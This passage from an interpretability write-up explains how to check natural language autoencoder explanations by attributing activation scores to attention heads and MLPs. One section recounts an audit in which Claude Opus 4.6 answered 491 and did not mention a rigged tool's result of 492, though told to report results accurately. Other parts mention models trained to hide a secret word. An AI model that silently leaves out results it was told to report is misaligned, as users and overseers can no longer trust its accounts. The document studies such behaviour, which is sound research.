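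A third option is to compare two claims. Ferrando and colleagues explain why a model predicts "has" and not "have" by dividing the difference between the two logits among the model's components. Similarly, one could subtract the direction for "mouse" from the direction for "rabbit", which cancels whatever supports both words equally. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses this cancellation to remove an offset that all tokens share. In one of its examples, the component scores, computed with the final normalization held fixed, add up to 0.04 more than the true difference of 4.31. Checking the total in this way is worthwhile before interpreting the individual scores.

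### Using the reconstructor to get a direction

The AR can supply a direction without any labelled texts. One runs it on the explanation $z$, runs it again on a version $z'$ with the claim removed or edited, and subtracts:

$$\delta_c = \mathrm{AR}(z) - \mathrm{AR}(z'), \qquad s_c(v) = \frac{\delta_c \cdot v}{\lVert \delta_c \rVert}$$

This takes two short runs of the AR per claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed such differences for steering, which is adding a vector to an activation to change what the model does. For the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. In another experiment, they averaged the difference over five explanations of the same activation, which should reduce the noise from any one wording. They did not use the differences to score components.

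Their deletion test turns out to be almost the same thing, since expanding the squares in its formula gives

$$\Delta(c) = 2\,\delta_c \cdot h - \big(\lVert \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 - \lVert \mathrm{AR}(z')\rVert^2\big)$$

If both reconstructions have the same length, the bracket is zero and $\Delta(c)$ is twice the dot product, so the result of the deletion test splits exactly among the components. However, the test is noisy for single claims, and splitting its result among 610 components doesn't make it more reliable.

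Some of the noise arises because the AR is a language model that responds to the whole text. Deleting a sentence changes the explanation's length and flow as well as its content. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" disturbs the text less, but the result then measures only the difference between the two, so a component that adds the shared meaning "small animal" gets no credit.

There is also a reason to expect that $\delta_c$ is better for steering than for reading. The AR learns by minimizing squared error, so its ideal output is the average of all activations that would get that explanation. The difference between two outputs is then roughly a difference between two averages. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared this kind of direction with others in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They took activations from texts with and without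 a property, computed the difference $\Delta\mu$ between the two averages and the covariance $\Sigma_W$ within each group, and tested the family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

A very large $\lambda$ makes this the plain difference of averages, while a small one gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for reading was.

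For example, suppose that "rabbit" adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, and that both coordinates also contain the same large random noise. The difference of averages is (1, 0), which is the sensible direction for pushing the model toward "rabbit". It is a poor direction for detecting "rabbit", because the noise is much larger than the 1. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly 1 if "rabbit" is present and 0 if it is not. The best reading direction is therefore proportional to (1, −1), even though the second coordinate contains no information about "rabbit".

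This complicates the component scores. A head that writes only to the second coordinate gets a negative score for "rabbit" under the reading direction, even though it only adds noise. A head that adds noise to the first coordinate gets a positive score under the difference of averages. The reading direction is better for deciding whether the activation supports the claim. There is a stronger case for the difference of averages, ideally with the average as the baseline, when deciding which component wrote the pattern that goes with the claim. Multiplying $\delta_c$ by $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$, with $\Sigma$ estimated from a large sample of ordinary activations, would turn it into a reading direction, but nobody seems to have tested this on an NLA.

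### Using the verbalizer's probability of the claim

A claim score can also come from the AV that wrote the claim. Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the claim's tokens and $z_{\text{pre}}$ the explanation before them. The AV's log-probability of the claim is

$$S_c(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{\mathrm{AV}}(c_k \mid z_{\text{pre}}, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}, h)$$

The score $S_c$ needs no probe, and it measures what made the AV write the claim. But it is not linear in $h$, so it doesn't split directly into a share for each component. The usual remedy is to take the gradient $\nabla S_c(h)$, the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of $h$. Component $j$'s share is then $a_j \cdot \nabla S_c(h)$. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the AV.

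This shortcut goes wrong for an NLA because the AV receives $h$ rescaled to a fixed length. Multiplying $h$ by any positive number therefore leaves $S_c$ unchanged, so $h \cdot \nabla S_c(h) = 0$ and the components' shares add up to zero, however strongly the activation supports the claim. With $u \cdot h / \lVert h \rVert$ as a stand-in for the AV's score, the invented vectors give shares of 0.18 for head A, −0.06 for head B, 0.13 for the MLP and −0.25 for the embedding. The embedding contains nothing about rabbits, but its share is negative because making it longer would shrink everything else after rescaling. Treating the scale factor as a constant removes this artefact.

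Saturation is another problem, which Jantsch and colleagues note for raw gradients in general. Once the AV is nearly certain of "rabbit", a small change to the activation barely affects the probability, so every share is small. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the activation. With the average activation $\bar h$ as the baseline, component $j$ gets

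$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (a_j - \bar a_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla S_c\big(\bar h + \alpha (h - \bar h)\big)\, d\alpha$$

and the shares add up to $S_c(h) - S_c(\bar h)$. In practice one replaces the integral by an average over perhaps a few dozen points, each of which costs another pass in both directions. Zero would be a bad baseline here. If the rescaling is part of the function, every point on the path from zero to $h$ gives the AV the same input. If one holds the scale fixed instead, the AV receives vectors much shorter than any in its training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it is sensitive to their length.

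Experiments on ordinary models show how much the choice of method matters. Jantsch and colleagues had several methods rank the input words behind a prediction in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested each ranking by removing either the top-ranked words or all the others. On factual sentences, gradient times input scored 8.7, hardly better than a random ranking at 8.6, while integrated gradients scored 14.6 and their own method 28.1. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, a simpler gradient method and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others, can disagree as soon as the score comes from a nonlinear probe, and the AV is far more nonlinear than such a probe. The point where the gradient is taken also matters. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) looks for the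 heads behind an SAE feature by multiplying a gradient by the difference between two runs, and defines two variants depending on which run supplies the gradient.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* warns that the AV shares the target model's priors, so better attribution can't fix the score itself. Subtracting $S_c(\bar h)$ removes the part of the probability that any activation would produce, but not the part that comes from the AV's inferences. If a head adds "carrot" and the AV guesses "rabbit" from that, the head will get a high share for "rabbit". That share correctly explains why the AV wrote "rabbit", but the activation may not have contained "rabbit" at all.

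The score also depends on wording. If the explanation has already mentioned a rabbit, a second mention is likely whatever the vector contains, so only the first mention is informative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) measures a word's probability separately from whether the oracle outputs that word or something close in meaning, because an oracle can give the right word a fair probability and still write a near-synonym. For an NLA, it would help to score several phrasings of the claim and subtract the score of a matched alternative such as "mouse".

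### Giving a component's output to the verbalizer

The most direct method is to skip the claim at first, rescale one contribution to the AV's usual input length, and read what the AV writes about it. In symbols,

$$z_j \sim \mathrm{AV}\!\left(\frac{a_j}{\lVert a_j \rVert}\right)$$

A person or a language model then judges whether $z_j$ supports the claim. The resulting score is crude, and there is no reason to expect scores to add up across components. Most of the compute goes to writing the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the length of an explanation as about 500 tokens, so four samples for each of 610 components would take about 1.2 million tokens for a single activation.

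Rescaling makes every contribution equally long. In the invented example, the embedding has length 10 and head B's contribution has length about 1.4, but the AV would receive both at the same length. A head that added almost nothing could therefore get a confident explanation, so one has to record the original lengths and read the explanations alongside them.

The larger difficulty is that the AV learned from whole activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the best evidence on how the AV handles other vectors. One experiment combines the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checks whether the explanation names the fourth, "queen". With the released NLAs for four open models, 80% to 87% of explanations named the target when the activations came from the words themselves, and they rarely mentioned the subtracted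 word. Where the third word's activation alone never produced the target, the combination still did so 77% to 82% of the time, so the AV wasn't just free-associating from that word.

These vectors are less unusual than they seem, because all of a model's activations share a common part, and adding two activations and subtracting another leaves one copy of it. A plain difference between two activations cancels the common part, so according to the study, such differences are likely to fall outside the AV's training data. A head's output is probably even more unusual, because it contains at most a portion of the common part and can lie only in the small subspace that the head's output matrix can reach.

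The study's test on plain differences is therefore more relevant. It used models trained further to keep a secret word, and the AV received the trained model's activation minus the original model's. For most of the secret words, at least one of four explanations named the word at some token position. But the success rate depended heavily on the position and was mostly below 30% within the user's prompt. The word "book" and, less often, "song" also appeared in explanations for models with quite different secrets. Someone who saw "book" in the explanation of a head's output would need to know how often the AV writes "book" for any unusual vector.

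On a harder task, identifying what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, the NLA's explanations averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the models. The study attributes part of the gap to the AV's tendency to open with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mention the actual subject only in passing. Descriptions of component outputs could easily have the same problem.

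Further training on differences raised the share of explanations naming the right secret word, for words the training had not included, from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Other verbalizers take partial vectors from the start. Karvonen and colleagues designed their activation oracles to accept differences and SAE features as well as activations, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to explain SAE directions without seeing any text in which they are active. A natural next step would be to train a verbalizer on the outputs of heads and MLPs.

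Until one exists, it may be better to keep the AV's input close to an ordinary activation. One could give it $\bar h + (a_j - \bar a_j)$, which is the average activation plus component $j$'s deviation from its average output, or $h - a_j$, the activation without the component's direct contribution. If "rabbit" disappears from the explanations of $h - a_j$ but remains when one instead subtracts a random vector of the same length, that is some evidence that the component supplied it. However, one contribution among 610 may be too small to change the text.

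## Attention heads: where the information came from

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so its claim score can be divided further among those tokens. This allows a fairly definite check of claims about the earlier text. If an explanation of the couplet's newline mentions a carrot, the heads that push the activation toward "carrot" should have read the token "carrot", or a token that already carried information from it.

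### Splitting a head's score by source token

Taking the dot product of the claim's direction $u$ with the formula for a head's output gives

$$u \cdot a_t = \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\; u \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_i)$$

Each term is the share of one source token. It is the attention weight on that token, multiplied by the claim score the head would produce if it put all its weight there. In the invented example, head A had a score of 2.0 for "rabbit", which might divide like this:

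| Source token | Attention weight | Score at full weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "carrot" | 0.12 | 15 | 1.80 |
| "grab" | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.00 |

The head puts most of its attention weight on the first token, but that token contributes almost nothing to the score. "Carrot" receives 12% of the weight and contributes 90% of the score.

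Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the same split on an image model, with image patches in place of tokens. They point out that the terms can be added over tokens to get each head's total, or over heads to get each source token's total. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the 588 heads that feed the Qwen activation produce 11,760 terms but only 20 token totals.

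The token totals may also be more reliable than the scores of single heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each learned feature could use any mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They present the work as preliminary and take this result as moderate evidence that models spread a single kind of information over several heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect the same but have no confirmed example from a real language model.

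The expected split depends on the claim. If the explanation mentions a rhyming couplet, the supporting heads should have attended to "rhyming" or "couplet". The invented line about a white jacket has no source in the prompt, so a high head score for it would suggest that the direction responds to something else, perhaps the casual tone.

"Rabbit" is harder, because the word does not occur before the newline. If a head reads "it" and contributes a lot toward "rabbit", either the vector at "it" already contained "rabbit" or the head's own matrices produced it from something related. Heads can do the second. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" and found a limited set of heads that connect features for "small" to features for "large". Scoring the vector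 at "it" directly, using a "rabbit" direction suited to that earlier layer, may help separate the two possibilities. A high score would suggest that the model had already represented the rhyme before the newline.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it must attend to some token even when none contains anything relevant. It also passes on only part of what it reads. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token without passing on anything relevant to the claim being checked.

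Luger and colleagues describe a good example from Claude Haiku 3.5, also involving rhyme. At the end of the word "gleam", one head attends to the newline after an earlier line ending in "dream". It finds that newline by matching the vowel sounds. The strongest term in the head's output goes from a feature for "the current token is a newline" to a feature for "say newline", so the head mainly writes a prediction that the line ends here. Anyone looking only at the attention pattern would instead conclude that the head brings in information about the rhyme, and might count it in favour of a claim that the model is matching "gleam" with "dream".

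The opposite problem is that the split by source token misses information because it takes the attention weights as given. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku in one prompt whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and in another whether it is red. In both cases, heads attend from the colour word back to "banana" and pick up fairly generic features there, but the heads that do so differ. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and writes something like "plausible property", while another does so when the colour doesn't fit and writes "discordant statement".

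Suppose an explanation says the model considers the statement false. The split would credit "banana" with the attended information and leave out the role of "red" in directing attention, even though changing "red" to "yellow" changes the answer. Kamath and colleagues showed how much the choice of head matters by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only where these heads compute their queries. The heads' attention shifted, and the answer went from yes to no.

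### Why the head looked there

The banana example shows that it can be necessary to explain the attention weights as well as the output. Kamath and colleagues do this with query-key (QK) attribution. Before softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of tokens is

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{(W_Q\, x_t) \cdot (W_K\, x_i)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and $d$ is the head's internal dimension. If both vectors are sums, $x_t = \sum_f q_f$ and $x_i = \sum_g k_g$, multiplying out gives

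$$s_{t,i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{f,g} (W_Q\, q_f) \cdot (W_K\, k_g)$$

Each term belongs to a pair, with one part from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. Kamath and colleagues use SAE features as the parts, plus a constant and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and then list the largest terms. One could also use the contributions of earlier heads and MLPs. The terms would still add up to the same total, but they would be labelled with components instead of concepts. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the matrices also depend on how far apart the tokens are.

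For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". QK attribution shows that the responsible heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only in these heads' key computations. The model then predicted generic names for aunts. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, which they attribute to later heads compensating when one stops attending.

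QK attribution explains a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If there are only two tokens and both score 5, each gets half the weight. If the second token's score rises to 8, the first token's weight drops to about 5%, although nothing about the first token has changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say finding the important competing tokens still takes manual inspection.

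### Information that arrives through another token

An attention head often reads information from a token other than the one where it originated. Kamath and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. They hypothesize that the model first copies "B" onto the token "1945", and that a later head reads "1945" and retrieves the letter. If so, the split by source token would attribute the letter to "1945", though it came from the label before it.

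Relayed information can also determine where a head attends. Luger and colleagues studied a head that tends to attend between places that do not belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In a text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

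QK attribution traced this attention partly to a Zambian feature at "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and another head had read that word and written Zambian features at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. Across 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the mismatch between the named country and Zambia matters but doesn't account for all of the 0.87.

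So a check that requires the supporting head to have read the word named in the claim would be too strict. If a head reads a seemingly irrelevant token, one can go back a step. The vector at that token is also a sum of contributions, so with attention weights and normalization held fixed, the token's share divides among the components that wrote there:

$$A_{t,i}\; u \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_i) = \sum_c A_{t,i}\; u \cdot (W_O W_V\, \tilde c_i)$$

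where $\tilde c_i$ is the contribution of component $c$ at token $i$ after the normalization. If the largest term comes from a head that read "carrot", the claim about the carrot is back on its feet.

Going back many steps this way is impractical because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE at every layer and tracing effects only from one layer to the next. They then calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features in neighbouring layers. The drawback is that links through MLPs are approximations that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

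### The tool that returned 492

The best-documented comparison of an NLA explanation with attention comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. The system prompt said that users could not see the tool's output, but it also said to report results accurately.

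Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations at many tokens of this transcript. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later attended back to this cached answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception and an incorrect answer only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

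They then built attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affected an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When the model produced its answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to the earlier one.

Features computed without the AV also show an early answer, which is good support for the first half of the story. The cached 491 is also relayed information, because the number was not written in the problem and the model had to compute it at those tokens before any head could retrieve it. The second half needs a slight correction. The explanations suggested that Claude used the cached answer instead of the tool's, but the graphs show both as competing sources, with the cached one outweighing the tool's.

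The published account of the case doesn't identify any heads or include an ablation, so it doesn't establish that Claude would have answered 492 if the relevant heads had been unable to read the cached answer. The graphs also provide no evidence about deception, so the view that Claude only registered the discrepancy depends on where the AV mentioned it. "Ends with 91" fits 391 as well as it fits 491.

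The design is still worth copying because the two sources contain different answers. If the tool had correctly returned 491, reading either source would have led to the same output. In an open model, one could take the direction for 491 minus the direction for 492 and split its score by head and source token. If the explanation is right, tokens in the original problem should have positive shares that outweigh the negative shares from the tool's output. Nobody seems to have published this test.

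### When one head is clearer than the sum

A claim may score poorly against the full activation even when one head strongly supports it, because the activation also contains hundreds of other contributions. The clearest evidence on this comes from Robbani's August 2026 preprint, *Readable, Faithful, Used*. Robbani took 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, and used Pew Research Center surveys to measure how differently each pair of groups answers. Robbani then gave Mistral-7B prompts describing a member of each group and measured how far apart the model's internal vectors for each pair were at the last token. The rank correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of distances is 1 if both rank the pairs of groups in the same order.

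Robbani calculated this correlation for 33 points in the residual stream, 32 MLP outputs and 1,024 heads. For groups defined by religion and party, the best head reached 0.60 and the best point in the residual stream only 0.26. But this comparison favors the heads, because the best of 1,024 will score well by chance alone. To measure this effect, Robbani shuffled the group labels many times and recorded the highest correlation among all the heads each time. The 95th percentile of these maximums was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the real labels, the best head exceeded this threshold for all six types.

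A second correction is to choose the location on one part of the data and score it on another. The table gives these held-out correlations. Heads might do better simply because they have fewer numbers (128, against 4,096 in the residual stream), so the table also includes a control, for which Robbani drew 1,024 random projections of the residual stream down to 128 numbers.

| Groups defined by | Best head | Best residual stream | Best random projection |
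|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Heads keep a clear advantage for five of the six types. The random projections do about as well as the full stream, so having fewer numbers doesn't explain the heads' advantage. Robbani found the same general pattern in Qwen3-8B.

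Applying these results to a written claim takes some care. Robbani reads each head before its output matrix, so the 128 numbers are not yet what the head adds to the activation. Also, the correlation describes the arrangement of many groups over many prompts, whereas an NLA explains one activation. Still, a weak score in the activation is clearly poor evidence that no head carried the information. It may be somewhat better evidence that the AV would have had trouble reading that information, since the AV gets only the sum.

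A head can also contain clear information that doesn't affect the output. One head in layer 11 had significant correlations for all six types, ranging from 0.33 to 0.67. But when Robbani copied this head's activations from one group's prompt into another's, the model's answers never shifted significantly in the right direction.

The problem of lucky winners applies to the 588 heads behind a Qwen activation. If their scores for a claim were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average even if no head had anything to do with the claim. Someone checking a claim could adapt Robbani's first correction by scoring the same heads on many unrelated claims and recording the highest score each time. The head that supports "rabbit" is interesting if its score is higher than nearly all of those.

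### Labelling heads with text

Checking would be easier if we already knew what each head tends to write. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled heads this way in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space, so that an image and its description get similar vectors. The image vector is a sum of contributions, so each head's contribution, after multiplication by a final matrix, lies in the same space as the captions. The dot product of that contribution with the vector for "an image with six subjects" is then a claim score. Any sentence can be scored this way without a probe, because its own vector provides the direction.

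TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, starts with a head's outputs on many images and a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description along which the outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. For one head, the top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so they labelled it "shapes". Other heads seemed to specialize in counting, colours or locations. Splitting the outputs by image patch gave some confirmation, since the patches containing triangles contributed most to the "isosceles triangle" direction.

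The labels also helped improve accuracy. On a dataset where the background misleads the model about the kind of bird pictured, removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends the procedure to all heads in several CLIP models. It uses ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled examples, to name what each head's descriptions have in common.

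CLIP is a favourable case, though. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled heads only in the last four attention layers, which account for nearly all the direct effect on the output, and they did not count indirect effects. A language model has no caption encoder for its middle layers. The nearest equivalent is the AR, but when Lin and Chanin informally tested it on written labels of SAE features, its outputs almost always matched the features' actual directions very poorly. A likely reason is that the AR's output includes the part common to all activations, which a feature's direction lacks. An obvious thing to try is subtracting the average activation first, both for features and for head contributions.

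Another option is to read a head's output as words. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) takes a transformation from heads that read text in images, applies it to the activations of image tokens, and converts the result directly into probabilities for vocabulary words. This takes two matrix multiplications per activation, but it yields single words, which are of limited use for checking a claim about a belief.

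A label may also cover only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for calculating line width and found that it also connects the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". Among years, it attends strongly only for those up to 1986. Someone who had labelled this head "line width" might have dismissed its support for a claim about a date. It is safer to use labels to find candidate heads and to rely on the split by source token for the text at hand.

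### HeadVis and the NLA viewer

These observations come from HeadVis, a tool that shows which tokens each head attends from and to across many texts. It ranks heads by measures such as how often they continue a repeated sequence, and groups their queries, keys and outputs to reveal separate behaviours. It also runs attributions for a chosen pair of tokens, including QK attribution and its counterpart for the output, which pairs features at the source token with the features the head writes.

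Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced in June that Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Neuronpedia also hosts NLAs for two of these models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so a reader can look up both explanations and heads for them on the same site.

Neuronpedia doesn't seem to show NLA explanations and attention head data side by side. Its NLA page has a chat, token selection and an explanation panel, with no sign of head data, although parts of the page load dynamically and could contain more. The June announcement presents the two tools separately, and no post title on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, mentions a combined view.

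Looking up heads by hand is a weak substitute. The HeadVis data on Neuronpedia come from a fixed collection of texts, and the open-source release lacks the two functions a check would need most: entering one's own text and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The head finder on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page lists eight top heads, but six of them are in layers 76 and 77. The NLA for that model reads layer 53, so those six heads run too late to have contributed to the activation it explains.

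## The MLP output: what was computed at the token itself

Copying by attention heads can't account for every claim in an explanation. For example, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't contain the word "Texas". If an explanation of one of its activations mentions Texas, some component must have produced that information from "Dallas". MLPs are the most likely source, since they transform what is already at a token.

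### Neurons and their output vectors

Because an MLP adds up its neurons' fixed output vectors $w_k$ with strengths $g_k$, its claim score splits exactly among the neurons:

$$u \cdot m = \sum_k g_k\,(u \cdot w_k)$$

The factor $u \cdot w_k$ is the same for every text, so one can compute it once per neuron and take only $g_k$ from the run under study.

A neuron whose output vector points away from a token can still raise that token's score if its strength $g_k$ is negative. The invented MLP with a score of 1.5 for "rabbit" might have two active neurons. One has strength 1 and output vector (0, 1, 0.5, 0), and contributes 1.0. The other has output vector (0, 1, −2, 0), which scores −1.0 for "rabbit", but its strength is −0.5, so it contributes +0.5. Such cases are common in gated MLPs, where a neuron multiplies two readings of its input. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author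 preprint, finds that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative strengths.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the idea that an MLP works like a memory. Each neuron's input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value that the match retrieves. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) took the dot product of each output vector with every token's vector in the model's output vocabulary and listed the 30 highest-scoring tokens. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least four of those tokens. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers".

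The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted some concept, in GPT-2 and in WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia.

| Vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The last row leaves out concepts made up of stopwords or punctuation. Including them would raise its figures to 46% and 39.4%. Even then, whole outputs are much harder to interpret than the vectors that make them up. An unhelpful verbalizer description of an MLP's output is therefore weak evidence against a claim, and the strongest neurons are worth examining separately.

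Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give another reason to split the output. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that reproduces its choice between verbs such as "is" and "are". They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than MLP output coordinates, and around 200 neurons reproduced the choice nearly perfectly. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, though, and a belief about being tested may involve far more neurons.

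A vocabulary list also can't rule out a claim, because a neuron with a meaningless word list may still carry information that later layers use. In Oskin's experiments, scores computed through the output vocabulary showed no relation between what one mid-layer component writes and what a later one reads (a correlation of −0.02). When Oskin scored both in the later component's own layer, the correlation was 0.28.

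### What support from an MLP suggests

Suppose an explanation of the activation at "Dallas" mentions Texas. If several MLPs at that token score highly for "Texas" and no attention head scores higher for "Texas" than for unrelated claims, the model probably retrieved the fact at that token. If the support for "Texas" at a later token comes from a head that attends to "Dallas", the model more likely retrieved the fact at "Dallas" and then moved it to the later token.

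This also helps check whether the AV made an inference itself. The AV could infer "Texas" from "Dallas", but the target model's MLPs run before the AV receives the activation. If their outputs contribute strongly to "Texas", the information doesn't come only from the AV.

An MLP may also amplify information already in its input. Oskin reports that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives, regardless of what the model is about to predict. One could therefore compare the claim's score before and after the MLP across many tokens. If the MLP's contribution rises in proportion to the score of its input, the MLP is amplifying existing information. If it adds a lot where the input scores near zero, it probably produced the information. This comparison is a suggestion and has not been published as a test.

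### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the Dallas prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The study replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. In the resulting attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", and there is also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

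Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested groups of features in the original model. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas", and inhibiting "say a capital" led to completions that weren't capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

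The swap is the best evidence for the middle step, since the answer changed with the state even though the city in the prompt stayed the same. But these experiments don't measure how much of the original answer came through the shortcut, and they don't locate "Texas" in a particular MLP, because a cross-layer feature can write to the outputs of several layers. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

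Arora and colleagues repeated the case using the actual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which avoids the errors of a trained substitute. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state. Steering these sets changed the output. The four released NLAs are for other models, so nobody seems to have compared this circuit with a written explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features at "it" activate features for the rhyme, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Steering away from these words and toward "green" changed the last word only when the researchers steered at the newline. This suggests that heads carried the rhyme to the newline and that MLPs there produced the candidate words, at least in this older model. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems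 they examined, so an explanation that mentions a planned word needs its own check.

### When the last MLP contributes little

An NLA explanation describes the activation after a certain layer. For the Qwen NLA, the MLP in that layer is only the last of 21, so a score of zero for it is almost no evidence about whether the explanation is correct. If this MLP's contribution has length 4, it can't score more than 4 for any claim, so when the activation scores 12 above average, at least two thirds of the support must come from elsewhere.

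Before drawing a conclusion, one should score all 21 MLPs and plot the running score $u \cdot h^{\ell}$ after each layer to see where the support enters. If the total, the embedding, and every head and MLP score no higher for the claim than for unrelated claims, the component view counts against the explanation, provided $u$ is a good direction.

The size and angle of each contribution help to interpret the plot. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures both for Llama 3.1 70B, calculating a layer's total contribution as the difference between two successive residual vectors. A positive cosine between a contribution and the existing vector means the layer strengthens what is there, a negative one means it removes some of it, and a value near zero means it writes in a new direction. In that model, the cosines change abruptly around the middle of the network, so a late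 MLP may not do the same kind of work as an early one.

### Passing an MLP's credit back

When an MLP combines "carrot" from one head with the rhyme from another to produce "rabbit", both heads may have direct scores of zero for "rabbit". They contribute indirectly, and measuring this requires tracing the MLP's contribution back to them.

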